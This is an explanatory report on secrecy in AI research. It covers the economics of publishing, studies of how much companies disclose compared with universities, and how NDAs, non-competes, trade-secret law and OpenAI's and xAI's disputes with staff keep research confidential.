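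A leading company has more to lose from publishing than a follower does, because its papers contain ideas its competitors lack. A follower's papers mostly describe ideas that the leader already has or has improved on, so they give away little except to other followers. The follower also has more to gain from openness, because few customers would pay for a closed model when a better one is available at a similar price, but many will take a somewhat weaker one that they can modify and run on their own machines. Meta also benefits if competition makes models cheap for everybody, because it earns its money from advertising.

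A company's rank among its competitors does not by itself determine how much it publishes. When DeepMind tightened its publication rules, investors were worried that Google had fallen behind OpenAI, Investing.com reported. A trailing company may still have methods that the leader lacks, and a leader with more chips can sometimes get more out of those methods than the trailing company can. Leaders can also release models weaker than their best, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

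The following example of the comparison uses assumed numbers. A leader has a new training method that competitors would discover on their own in seven months, or could put to use within three months of reading about it. Publishing at once therefore gives up four months of lead, and each month is worth $20 million to the leader. Immediate publication would bring it $30 million through easier hiring, reputation and outside improvements. That benefit falls to $20 million after a three-month delay and $10 million after six months, since somebody else may get the credit first. A follower that publishes the same method at once also gives up four months of lead, but only against other followers, and each month is worth $2 million to it. Publishing brings it $40 million, mostly from adoption.

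| Assumed values, in millions of dollars | Leader publishes at once | Leader waits three months | Leader waits six months | Follower publishes at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months of lead given up | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Value of a month | 20 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Cost of publishing | 80 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| Benefit of publishing | 30 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Net gain | −50 | 0 | +10 | +32 |

Publishing after a six-month embargo would not shorten the leader's lead here. Competitors who read the paper in month six would need until month nine to get the method working, but they would already have it by month seven through their own research. Publishing at once would be the leader's best choice only if a month of lead were worth less than about $3.3 million. If a month were worth between that and $10 million, waiting three months would be best.

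The result also depends on how soon competitors would find the method themselves. If they needed twelve months instead of seven, the six-month embargo would give up three months, or $60 million, for a benefit of $10 million, and the leader would do better not to publish. An embargo therefore suits ideas that others are about to find. Real reviewers cannot know these numbers, and the comparison leaves out the benefits to everyone else. If a method would save other developers $100 million, the company counts none of it.

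### Publishing results and keeping the method

A company can avoid much of the downside of publishing by reporting what a model has done without explaining how it built the model. This works well in mathematics, because other people can check a proof without knowing how it was found.

In February 2026, OpenAI published its model's attempts at all ten problems of First Proof, a public challenge. OpenAI (2026) judged at least five likely to be correct and acknowledged that another, which it had first believed correct, was wrong. It also published examples of prompts that approximated how its staff had worked with the models. That summer, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported results from an internal version of its next major model and put the total cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. Willison noticed that OpenAI had not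 disclosed how many other problems it had tried without success, so readers could not tell how reliable the model was.

The release of October 6 was much larger and partly answered that question. According to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 problems and posted 722 of its manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. If each family corresponds to one problem, the model produced something worth posting for about one problem in eleven. On average, each result took about as much computing as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking, and nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Many of the proofs came with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. OpenAI also posted ten summaries of the model's reasoning but did not release the model.

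Competitors still learned that one general agent could get such results from one prompt, so they had less reason to spend money on elaborate teams of agents. They did not learn what training had made the model so good. A paper on a new optimizer could not report its result while withholding its method, because the optimizer itself is the result.

A week before the release, an advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton had called on AI companies to stop testing hard problems on private models and to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. The group feared "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". OpenAI's averages partly met the request for publication, but the company had still used an unreleased model. OpenAI has released a prompt in at least one other case. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told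 Scientific American that most of that prompt was meant to get the model to put in enough effort. Other researchers could reuse such a prompt, but they would still need a model capable of doing the work.

On November 22, OpenAI published a record of how its pretraining had improved, a subject closer to its core business. The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that a tester takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averages the results. Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one quarter would score 1.39.

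OpenAI tested 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on part of its own private code, which the models had not seen in training. Its staff had talked about this test before. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes them joking that a model "is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code). The figures, however, were new. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. This means the typical probability a model gave to the right token grew by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second.

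Competitors could see from the chart when OpenAI's pretraining had begun to improve quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also pointed out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, and concluded that OpenAI's progress between the two had come almost entirely from later stages of training. But the chart does not show how OpenAI improved its pretraining. Raschka wanted the results plotted against computing power. Without that, outsiders cannot tell whether the gains came from better methods or larger training runs. Competitors also cannot run the test on their own models, because the code is private.

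In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, acknowledged that publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Pachocki thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed that concern, and proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and other labs to publish their own figures.

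Anthropic published its own loss curve twelve days after OpenAI released similar data. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) noted that labs rarely share such data and presented the curve as a response in kind. He also warned that loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin had suspected, without inside information, that the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment included similar figures. If he was right, Anthropic published in December the kind of figures it had considered too sensitive a month earlier, after its main competitor had published first.

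## How far universities and companies differ, by measurement

Researchers have tried to measure how much universities and companies share by counting papers, code releases and answers to a standard list of questions. Few of these studies compare the two directly, and a low count can have causes other than secrecy.

### Papers from the most valuable AI startups

On July 16, 2026, John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies how scientists do research, and several colleagues posted a preprint called *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*. A unicorn is a private company valued at more than $1 billion. The team identified all 317 AI unicorns that existed between 1998 and 2025. It found 2,077 journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints with a company researcher as first or last author, the positions that usually go to the people who led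 the work. Of these, 688 were preprints. Roughly Daily's *Science is a cooperative enterprise spanning the generations* reprints most of a news report on the study from the journal *Science*.

More than half of the companies had never led a paper. Together, the unicorns accounted for about one in every 1,000 AI papers published in 2025. The top 5% of companies, or about sixteen, received more than 90% of all citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. At OpenAI, which has roughly 4,500 employees, only eight researchers had written five or more of the qualifying papers. Companies based in China consistently published more than those in the United States.

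A company may have no papers because it has done no research worth publishing. Many startups, for example, build products on other companies' models. Others do research but don't publish it. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, one commenter said their startup released some of its code and wrote blog posts, but the staff had more urgent things to do than write papers. Another said their startup published nothing, partly to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from copying six months of work. The study would count zero papers in all three cases, and anonymous comments can't show how common each reason is.

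Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, objected that the study did not track blog posts and technical reports, where many companies now announce their research and release code or data. This is a serious gap, since Anthropic, for example, publishes much of its research on the inner workings of its models on its own website. Counting such work would probably reduce the number of companies that appear to publish nothing.

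It would not settle Ioannidis's main concern, which is how outsiders can tell whether a company's claims are true. In 2015 he was the first to point out publicly that Theranos, a blood-testing company that turned out to be a fraud, had no peer-reviewed studies. A company can leave whatever it likes out of a blog post, which no independent reviewer has to approve. Ghosh's test is whether a company releases enough code, data or weights for others to check its work and build on it. By that test, a blog post released with weights can rank above a conference paper without them.

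The study also excludes Google, Meta and Microsoft, because they are not private startups. Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, found that Google, OpenAI and Meta had developed a large share of the algorithmic innovations behind language models and led on various citation measures. Because the unicorn count omits Google and Meta, it is weak evidence about corporate research as a whole.

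### Companies' share of papers and of models

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, which covers companies of every size, counted about 258,000 English-language AI publications in 2024. Of those with known author institutions, universities produced 68.1% and companies 11.5%. The companies' share is more than 100 times the share Ioannidis and his colleagues found for unicorns a year later, although the two studies used different methods.

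Companies have a far larger share of the leading models. The research organization Epoch AI keeps a list of notable models, chosen for advances in performance, historical importance or high citation rates. Of the 102 models on the list for 2025, companies made 93 on their own and universities made two. So the organizations that know most about building such models write only about one AI paper in nine. But academics would write most of the papers even if companies kept no secrets, because there are many academics and their careers depend on publishing.

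Companies produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2022 but only six of those from 2024. The fall may reflect both a retreat from publishing and more joint work with universities. The count of six must exclude papers that companies wrote with universities, because Google alone contributed to seven of the 2024 papers. Citations to recent papers are still accumulating, which could change the list.

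### What developers disclose about leading models

The AI Index also tracks what developers release with each notable model. In 2020, about as many models had open-source training code as had unreleased code. By 2023, developers were withholding the code for most models, and the gap has widened since. In 2025, they withheld it for 81 of the 102 models and made it open source for four.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing the number of weights, the size of the training data or the length of training for several of their most expensive models, which distorts the long-term charts. The highest reported number of weights has stayed near one trillion for three years, but Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) notes that frontier labs have stopped reporting it. The chart may be flat only because the largest models are missing from it.

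Outsiders can still estimate how much computing power a developer used. For a standard transformer, a common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If the developer withholds N or D, Epoch can use the number and speed of the chips and how long they ran. If it doesn't know those either, it can compare the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose computing power is known. Each step down this list makes the estimate less certain. But there is no similar way to work out which texts a company trained on, so withholding the training data hides more than withholding the computing power.

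The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers a wider range of subjects. Its team, led by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores each company out of 100, with one point for each listed piece of information it discloses about its flagship model. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. The average score rose sharply in the second edition and then fell most of the way back.

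| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents that the team collected |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports that the companies prepared |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Company reports for seven, documents that the team collected for six |

Part of this rise and fall comes from changes in the index. In 2024, companies could earn points by disclosing new information in their reports to the team, and on average they did so on 16.6 of the 100 questions. In 2025, the team rewrote many questions and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, demanded more for several of them. It also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and all four scored below average. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, still nine points below the 2024 figure.

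Newcomers don't affect the scores of individual companies, though new questions still can. Between 2024 and 2025, Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second to last in 2025. The best evidence of growing secrecy comes from companies that stopped answering questions they had answered before. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the number of operations used to train its model (6 × 10²³), the energy used and the carbon emitted. It gave none of these figures in 2025, even though its overall score of 66 was one of the highest.

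Wan and colleagues found that companies disclosed least about their training data and computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. The team suggests that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very high one.

A company's total score is a poor measure of how much its competitors can learn from what it discloses. Companies can earn points for disclosing water use, government contracts and protections for whistleblowers, none of which would help anyone build a model. Only three of the 100 questions fall under training methods, and they cover the stages of training, the objective of each stage and access to the code. DeepSeek published a detailed account of how it trained R1, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which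 all develop open-weight models, averaged only about 30. The middle group, which includes these three as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, averaged 36. DeepSeek did not submit a report to the index, and companies that did generally scored higher.

Neither index can show how far universities and companies differ in describing their models. The transparency index scored only companies in 2025, and two university models are too few for a comparison. Apertus shows how much a public group can disclose, but it is only one project.

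### Code released with conference papers

An older study compared the two sides directly. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, took a random sample of 565 papers from NeurIPS. Of these, 94 presented a new model, and the authors of 69 had made its code available. The researchers then estimated how the chance of releasing code changed with the share of authors who worked in industry. Their model has the form

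ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − 1.52 × f + other terms

where p is the probability that the authors release their code, f is the fraction of authors from industry, and a is a constant. The other terms adjust for the number of authors and the year. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, so going from no industry authors to only industry authors multiplies the odds of release by e⁻¹·⁵², or about 0.22.

In the sample, 81.4% of all-academic teams released their code, which is odds of about 4.4 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.22 gives slightly less than 1 to 1 for an all-industry team, or a probability of about 49%. The study describes industry teams as about 32% less likely to release code, but the difference is 32 percentage points, which makes them about 40% less likely in relative terms.

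The estimate is also imprecise, because it rests on only 94 papers. The coefficient has a standard error of 0.719 and a 95% confidence interval from about −2.93 to −0.11. With the academic rate held at 81.4%, that interval corresponds to a rate of about 19% to 80% for all-industry teams. The data therefore suggest that industry teams released code less often, but they don't show whether the gap was small or large.

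The analysis also did not adjust for the kind of model. In a separate sample of NeurIPS papers from 2021, Besiroglu and colleagues found that teams with industry authors reported using hardware about five times as powerful as that of other teams. Code for a large model may be hard to release because it depends on a company's internal software, even if nobody wants to keep it secret. It may also be worth more to competitors. University groups training models of the same size might have released less code too.

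All the papers in the sample date from 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT gave companies more reason to protect their methods. Code release was becoming more common at the time, and NeurIPS has since made reproducibility a requirement for papers. More importantly, the sample contains only work that companies allowed their researchers to submit, so a company that withheld its most valuable papers and released the code for all the others would have a perfect record for releasing code.

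### What researchers think people should share

Industry researchers might release less code than academics because they believe less in openness. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues looked for such a difference in belief in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In September and October 2019, they emailed a survey to 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 completed at least part of it.

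The survey asked how openly researchers should share parts of their work. Each respondent saw three parts, chosen at random from seven, and rated each on a six-point scale from "it doesn't matter" to "it must be shared every time". 84% of respondents chose the top rating for a general description of the methods, but only 22% did so for the trained model. Respondents thought researchers should almost always share results and detailed methods. On average, they thought sharing code, training data and trained models should be encouraged but not required.

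Zhang and colleagues found no significant differences between the answers of academics and industry researchers, but the survey could have missed a modest difference. Each person rated three of the seven parts, so at most about 225 people rated any one part, and only some of them worked in industry. Academics were also more likely to respond, and the sample left out industry researchers who never publish at these conferences, who may care less about openness or work for companies that don't let them publish.

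The questions were about what researchers should do in general, not what respondents had shared or what their employers allowed. A Google researcher could have answered that code must always be shared, then published a paper without its code because the company refused permission.

Employers' rules probably explain more of the gap than researchers' beliefs do. The survey found no clear difference in beliefs, while the code study, which drew on a similar group of people at about the same time, found some difference in behavior. Company practices have also changed faster than most people's principles do. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reports that big technology companies spent a decade attracting academics by promising they could keep publishing. After ChatGPT's release, the top AI companies began asking employees to keep their achievements secret and in some cases to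 stop publishing. DeepMind's embargo also applied to scientists who already worked there.

Beliefs may still matter, because people choose where to work. Researchers who care most about publishing may leave a secretive company, and those who stay may come to accept its rules. Some researchers also favor restraint for reasons unrelated to profit. In the same survey, 59% agreed that research institutions should discuss a paper's ethical implications before publishing it. The answers are seven years old, and researchers at frontier labs may have since become more willing to withhold work they consider dangerous.

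### Fewer papers, fewer details and unwritten results

A company can be secretive by publishing fewer papers, leaving more details out of the papers it does publish, or never writing up some results. These studies measure some forms of secrecy better than others.

The unicorn study and the AI Index both show that companies write a small share of the literature, but they do not show whether companies are publishing less than they used to. Detecting that would require tracking the number of papers per researcher at the same company over several years. Even this would miss delays, because a paper held back for six months is still counted, sometimes in the following year's total.

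There is better evidence that companies now leave out more details. Developers withhold the training code for most notable models, and some companies have stopped disclosing certain figures. A count of papers can fail to show this at all, because OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 counts the same as Google's far more revealing paper on the transformer.

None of these studies measures results that nobody wrote up, because there is no document to count. A company's own records of rejected drafts would also miss some, since researchers who expect a refusal may never write a draft. Universities have unwritten results too, especially from failed experiments. Asking researchers directly can help, as it did in the 2000 survey of geneticists. Researchers at frontier labs would be harder to survey, because a truthful answer about what they have held back could break their confidentiality agreements.

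## Employment contracts, NDAs and financial penalties

Companies protect most of their secrets through contracts with their staff. If the researcher who improved the optimizer works at a frontier lab, their duty of confidentiality began when they took the job, before they had the idea, and will continue after they leave. The contracts are usually confidential too, so outsiders learn the terms mainly from lawsuits and leaks. The terms of two AI companies have become public in some detail, OpenAI's in 2024 through former employees and xAI's in 2025 when it sued a former engineer.

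### What a researcher signs

A new employee typically signs one document that combines an NDA with an assignment of inventions. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, quotes much of its own version in its *Complaint* (2025). The agreement covers source code, data, know-how and any other non-public information that a competitor could use to the company's disadvantage. Employees may not disclose, use or publish any of this unless their work requires it or an officer of the company agrees. The duty applies during and after employment, with no stated end in the terms xAI quotes. A researcher could therefore break it by telling a friend about a failed experiment years after leaving, if the information was still private and useful to competitors.

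The assignment clause gives the company ownership of whatever the researcher invents in the job. Under California law, an employer cannot claim an invention that someone made entirely on their own time, without the company's equipment or secrets. But this protection doesn't cover inventions that relate to the employer's business or planned research, so a lab researcher who worked out a better optimizer at home on a Sunday would still have to assign it to the company.

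A researcher may also have to sign an NDA that covers a single project. When employees leave xAI, they sign a certificate stating that they have searched for the company's documents and returned them all. They must give xAI a copy of any confidential information on their own devices, delete it from those devices, and let the company check that they have done so.

Some employers also offer a separation agreement, in which the employee gives up legal claims against the company, usually in return for severance pay. The agreement may contain a non-disparagement clause, which restricts more than an NDA does because it can forbid true criticism that reveals no secret.

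| Term | What the employee may not do | Usual duration | What the company can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDA | Reveal or misuse confidential information | Often as long as the information stays secret | Dismiss the employee, seek a court order, claim damages |
| Assignment of inventions | Keep or sell inventions related to the job | Covers inventions made during employment | Ask a court to confirm that the company owns the invention |
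| Non-disparagement clause | Criticize the company | Set by the contract, sometimes for life | Claim damages or withhold agreed benefits |
| Non-compete | Join or start a competitor after leaving | Three months to two years, where lawful | Seek an order keeping the person out of the new job |
| Paid notice period | Start another job before the notice ends | One to twelve months | Stop paying, or seek an order |

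A court order is often more useful to the company than damages, which can't make a secret private again. US courts normally grant such orders only when damages would not be an adequate remedy, so xAI's staff agree in advance that any violation would cause "immediate and irreparable injury". They also agree that xAI need not post a bond, the deposit that compensates the other side if an order turns out to be unjustified. Judges can still decide for themselves whether the harm is irreparable.

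### Non-competes in California and notice periods in Britain

An NDA lets a researcher join a competitor as long as they don't disclose their former employer's confidential information. The former employer can seldom tell whether they comply, so many companies would prefer to stop researchers from joining competitors at all.

In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, companies generally cannot stop a researcher from leaving one lab and immediately joining another. A law dating from 1872 voids almost every contract that bars someone from a lawful profession, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. Since 2024, it has also been illegal for an employer to try to enforce a non-compete that an employee signed elsewhere. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this freedom helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston, because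 engineers who changed jobs spread know-how between companies.

In some states outside California, employers can get an effect similar to a non-compete without having one, by arguing that a former employee could not do the new job without using the old employer's secrets. This argument is called inevitable disclosure. In 1995 a federal appeals court accepted it from PepsiCo and upheld an order that kept one of the company's managers out of a job at Quaker for several months. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by a partner at the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden, explains that California courts reject the theory because it would turn an ordinary confidentiality agreement into a non-compete. Under California law, neither knowing a secret nor being likely to use it counts as misappropriation.

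British employers can delay an employee's move to a competitor in two ways. They can write a long notice period into the contract and, when someone resigns, tell them to stay at home on full pay until it ends. During this garden leave, the person is still an employee and cannot work for anyone else, and being at home keeps them from seeing new confidential material. The contract can also include a non-compete that starts when the job ends. Courts will enforce a non-compete only if it protects a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets, and goes no further than reasonably necessary.

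In April 2025, former employees of Google DeepMind, which is based in London, told reporters that the company had used non-compete agreements to keep some British staff from joining competitors for six months, and some senior researchers for a year, while continuing to pay them. Google said it used non-competes selectively. Some researchers complained that a year was a long time to be away from a field that changes so quickly, and that new employers were reluctant to wait.

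But a year's absence also protects the company. In the earlier example of a new training method, competitors would have found the method on their own within seven months, so a researcher who joined them after twelve could tell them nothing new about it. If each month of lead is worth $20 million, as that example assumed, paying a researcher $1 million to stay away for a year costs about as much as losing a day and a half of lead. The company would waste the money if a colleague without such a clause left for the same competitor.

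### Trade-secret law

A contract binds only the people who sign it. If a researcher describes an old employer's secret optimizer to a new employer, the old employer can sue the researcher for breaking the NDA, but not the new employer. Under trade-secret law, it can sue both. US states have their own trade-secret laws, and since 2016 the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has allowed owners of trade secrets to sue in federal court.

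The act covers financial, business, scientific, technical, economic and engineering information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The information must also have economic value because people who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. A new optimizer that makes training cheaper would probably qualify while only the lab's staff knew about it, but not after someone described it in a public preprint.

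Companies use their NDAs as evidence for the first test. xAI also listed background checks, security training, encrypted devices and a dedicated security team, and claimed nearly everything it had developed as trade secrets, including weights, training data, tuning methods and know-how. A court may accept much less. As Beck Reed Riden points out, confidential information is not a trade secret if people in the field generally know it, and many courts require a company to identify each secret precisely enough for the other side to respond.

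The owner must then prove misappropriation, which includes acquiring a secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that it was obtained by improper means such as theft, misrepresentation or breach of a duty of secrecy. Some kinds of disclosure and use without the owner's consent also count.

The act expressly permits independent discovery and reverse engineering. If a university group found the same optimizer improvement through its own experiments, it could publish, and the lab would have no claim even if it could prove it was first. A competitor could also buy access to a model and try to infer its architecture from its speed and outputs. The customer's contract might forbid this, but the model's provider would then normally have to sue for breach of contract rather than under the act.

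The law protects trade secrets less strongly than patents because the owners of secrets give the public nothing in return. A patent holder has to describe the invention publicly, but can then stop everyone else from using it, including people who discovered it independently, usually until 20 years after the application. The US Supreme Court relied partly on this difference in 1974 when it let states keep their trade-secret laws alongside federal patent law, reasoning that few inventors who could get a patent would settle for the weaker protection. AI developers often do, because a patent on a training method would reveal to competitors how it worked, and the owner would struggle to detect private use.

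A court can order people to stop using a trade secret. It can also award the owner damages for its losses, plus any profit the other side made that isn't already counted in those losses, or a reasonable royalty instead. If the misappropriation was willful and malicious, the court can add up to twice that amount, so an owner that lost $10 million could receive as much as $30 million. Owners normally have three years to sue from when they discovered the misappropriation or should have discovered it. Trade secret theft is also a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison.

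The act also protects people who change jobs. A judge may not bar someone outright from taking a new job, and may set conditions on that job only if there is evidence that the person threatens to misuse a secret, not merely because of what they know. A company that sues in bad faith may have to pay the other side's legal fees.

### Fixed sums, damages and lost pay

Suppose a researcher thinks only about money. The threat of a penalty will stop them from selling a secret if

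p × F > G

where p is the probability that the company detects and proves the breach, F is what the researcher would then lose, and G is what they gain by selling. If a competitor offers $2 million and the chance of proof is one in ten, the researcher would have to stand to lose more than $20 million. Most people could not pay that, and a company can't make it enforceable just by writing it into a contract.

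Courts enforce an agreed sum for breaking a contract, known as liquidated damages, if it is a reasonable attempt to estimate a loss that would be hard to prove later. They reject it as a penalty if its purpose is to frighten people into keeping the contract. In California, such a sum in an ordinary commercial or employment contract is valid unless the person challenging it shows that it was unreasonable when the parties agreed to it. Judges ask whether it was reasonable in relation to the range of harm that the parties could have foreseen.

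British courts have been more flexible since 2015, when the UK Supreme Court decided that a sum is a penalty only if it is out of all proportion to the legitimate interest it protects. In the same ruling, the court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying the two free hours at a shopping center's car park. The operator had lost nothing from the overstay, but it had good reason to keep spaces available for other customers.

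A lab that charged $5 million for any breach of its NDA would have trouble enforcing the charge under either rule. A researcher would owe the same amount for mentioning a project's code name as for handing over a full training recipe, so the figure could hardly be an estimate of the harm. Charges that varied with the type of leak would be easier to defend, but the lab would have to estimate in advance how much each type would cost it.

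Neither xAI nor OpenAI is known to have set a fixed sum that staff would owe for a breach of confidentiality. The nearest well-documented example is Apple's contract with GT Advanced Technologies, a sapphire supplier that went bankrupt in October 2014. GT's lawyers told the court that the company could owe Apple $50 million for each breach of confidentiality, and asked to keep documents about the relationship sealed. The two companies settled, so no judge decided whether the sum was a penalty. A court would be more skeptical of such a clause in an employee's contract than in one between two large companies with lawyers.

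Damages for proven harm can be much larger than most employees could pay. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving cars, left in 2016 to start a company that Uber soon bought. Google took him to arbitration for breaking his contract, and in March 2020 a California court confirmed an award of $179 million against him. He filed for bankruptcy the same day. Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, separately sued Uber over trade secrets and settled in 2018 for Uber shares worth about $245 million.

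A company can withhold money from an employee who leaks more easily than it can collect money from them. It can dismiss them, which ends their salary and any future bonus, and cancel their unvested equity, meaning shares or options they would have earned by staying longer. In 2009 the California Supreme Court allowed Citigroup to cancel the unvested shares of a broker who resigned, because he had not yet earned them. Taking back vested equity is much harder to justify, since the employee has already done the work for it.

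The threat of losing equity also stops deterring employees once they have sold it. xAI says it arranged two deals, partly to keep its former engineer Xuechen Li, in which he sold about $7 million of shares. It alleges that he copied its files on July 25, 2025, the day he received the second payment, and resigned three days later.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

On May 17, 2024, shortly after several prominent employees had left OpenAI, Vox published the first of two reports on the company's exit agreements, which contained an NDA and a non-disparagement clause. According to a passage that Willison quotes, the agreements barred former employees from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

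Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that spring, refused to sign. He later said that the equity he expected to lose was about 85% of his family's net worth. The amount at stake depended on how long a person had worked there and how much the company was worth, not on the harm a remark might cause, so a mildly critical interview could cost someone as much as leaking a model's weights. OpenAI reversed its policy before any court ruled on whether the threat was enforceable. Business Insider reported that a California employment lawyer had told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

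OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied the day after the first report that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He apologized for the clause and said he had not known about it. On May 22, Vox published documents that made his claim not to have known harder to believe. On April 10, 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that handled OpenAI's equity. According to Business Insider, several passages in these papers gave that company almost unlimited power over the equity. Gizmodo noted that other senior executives had also signed such documents. Executives sign many papers they have not read closely, so although Altman's signature proves that he approved the terms, he may not have noticed them.

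The second report also described how OpenAI got people to sign. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the offer expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer and understand a long and complex document. Former employees also feared that OpenAI would exclude them from the sales it organized, which were their only way to turn their equity into cash because the company was private.

Within a day of that report, OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it had not canceled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. CNBC saw the memo, and *OpenAI Fallout* reproduces parts of CNBC's account. OpenAI also said it would not enforce the non-disparagement clauses or the non-solicitation clauses, which typically forbid people to recruit former colleagues. It promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former staff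 from existing ones, except where the promise was mutual. In June, it told current and former staff that they could take part in share sales on the same terms. Former staff still had to protect OpenAI's confidential information, so they could now criticize its safety work but could not necessarily reveal the evidence.

That July, the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements with its staff. They alleged that the agreements had made staff give up their right to whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing such reports. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already changed its exit paperwork. The SEC rarely comments on complaints,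 and no resulting penalty against OpenAI is publicly known.

The clauses worked as long as nobody would talk about them. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Vox's observation that speculation had spread because no former employee would explain why people were leaving. Once outsiders learned of the threat, it damaged OpenAI's reputation more than most of the criticism it was meant to prevent would have, and the company dropped it within a week.

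### xAI's case against a former engineer

Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first twenty or so engineers and worked on its Grok models, with access to every part of the technology. In July 2025 he accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI alleges that he then renamed and compressed confidential files, copied them from his work laptop to a personal account, and deleted his browser history and system logs. On August 1, his last day, he signed the certificate stating that he had returned everything.

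xAI discovered the copying ten days later, during a routine review of logs from its security software. By its account, Li admitted taking the files at two meetings with his lawyer present and gave it a handwritten statement. He agreed to let investigators examine his devices and accounts, but the passwords he provided did not include the one for the most important account, which he had changed on the day xAI first wrote to him. His lawyers said he did not remember it. xAI sued on August 28 for breach of contract, misappropriation of trade secrets, fraud and violation of a California computer-crime law.

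On September 2, Judge Rita Lin found enough evidence to grant xAI an emergency order, which did not require proof that anyone had used the files. The *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for up to 14 days and to list every place where he had stored xAI's information. It also barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor, or discussing the subject with their staff, until xAI confirmed that he no longer had any of its information.

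For a while, this restriction kept Li out of his field as completely as a non-compete would have. But it depended on files that xAI said he had taken, and was to end once they were gone. A non-compete would also have covered what he remembered. The order was due to expire on October 7, 2025, unless the court or the parties extended it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025), Li's lawyer worried that some of the order's demands could make Li incriminate himself, because he also faced a criminal investigation. OpenAI withdrew its job offer.

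### xAI's case against OpenAI

That September, xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that eight engineers and executives had left for OpenAI in quick succession, and that Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, had taken source code and other confidential material. Several of those who left had been in touch with the same OpenAI recruiter on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and had downloaded xAI material while negotiating their new jobs.

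Lin dismissed the case on February 24, 2026. At this stage xAI only had to allege, not prove, facts that would make OpenAI liable. OpenAI would be liable only if it had itself acquired, disclosed or used a secret, or encouraged somebody to steal one. Beck Reed Riden explains that xAI had described what the employees did before they joined OpenAI but not what OpenAI did. xAI did not allege that OpenAI had received the files, put them into its systems or made anyone's job depend on handing them over.

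xAI's success against Li had also weakened this second case. He never started work at OpenAI, so there was no reason to infer that the company had benefited from anything he took.

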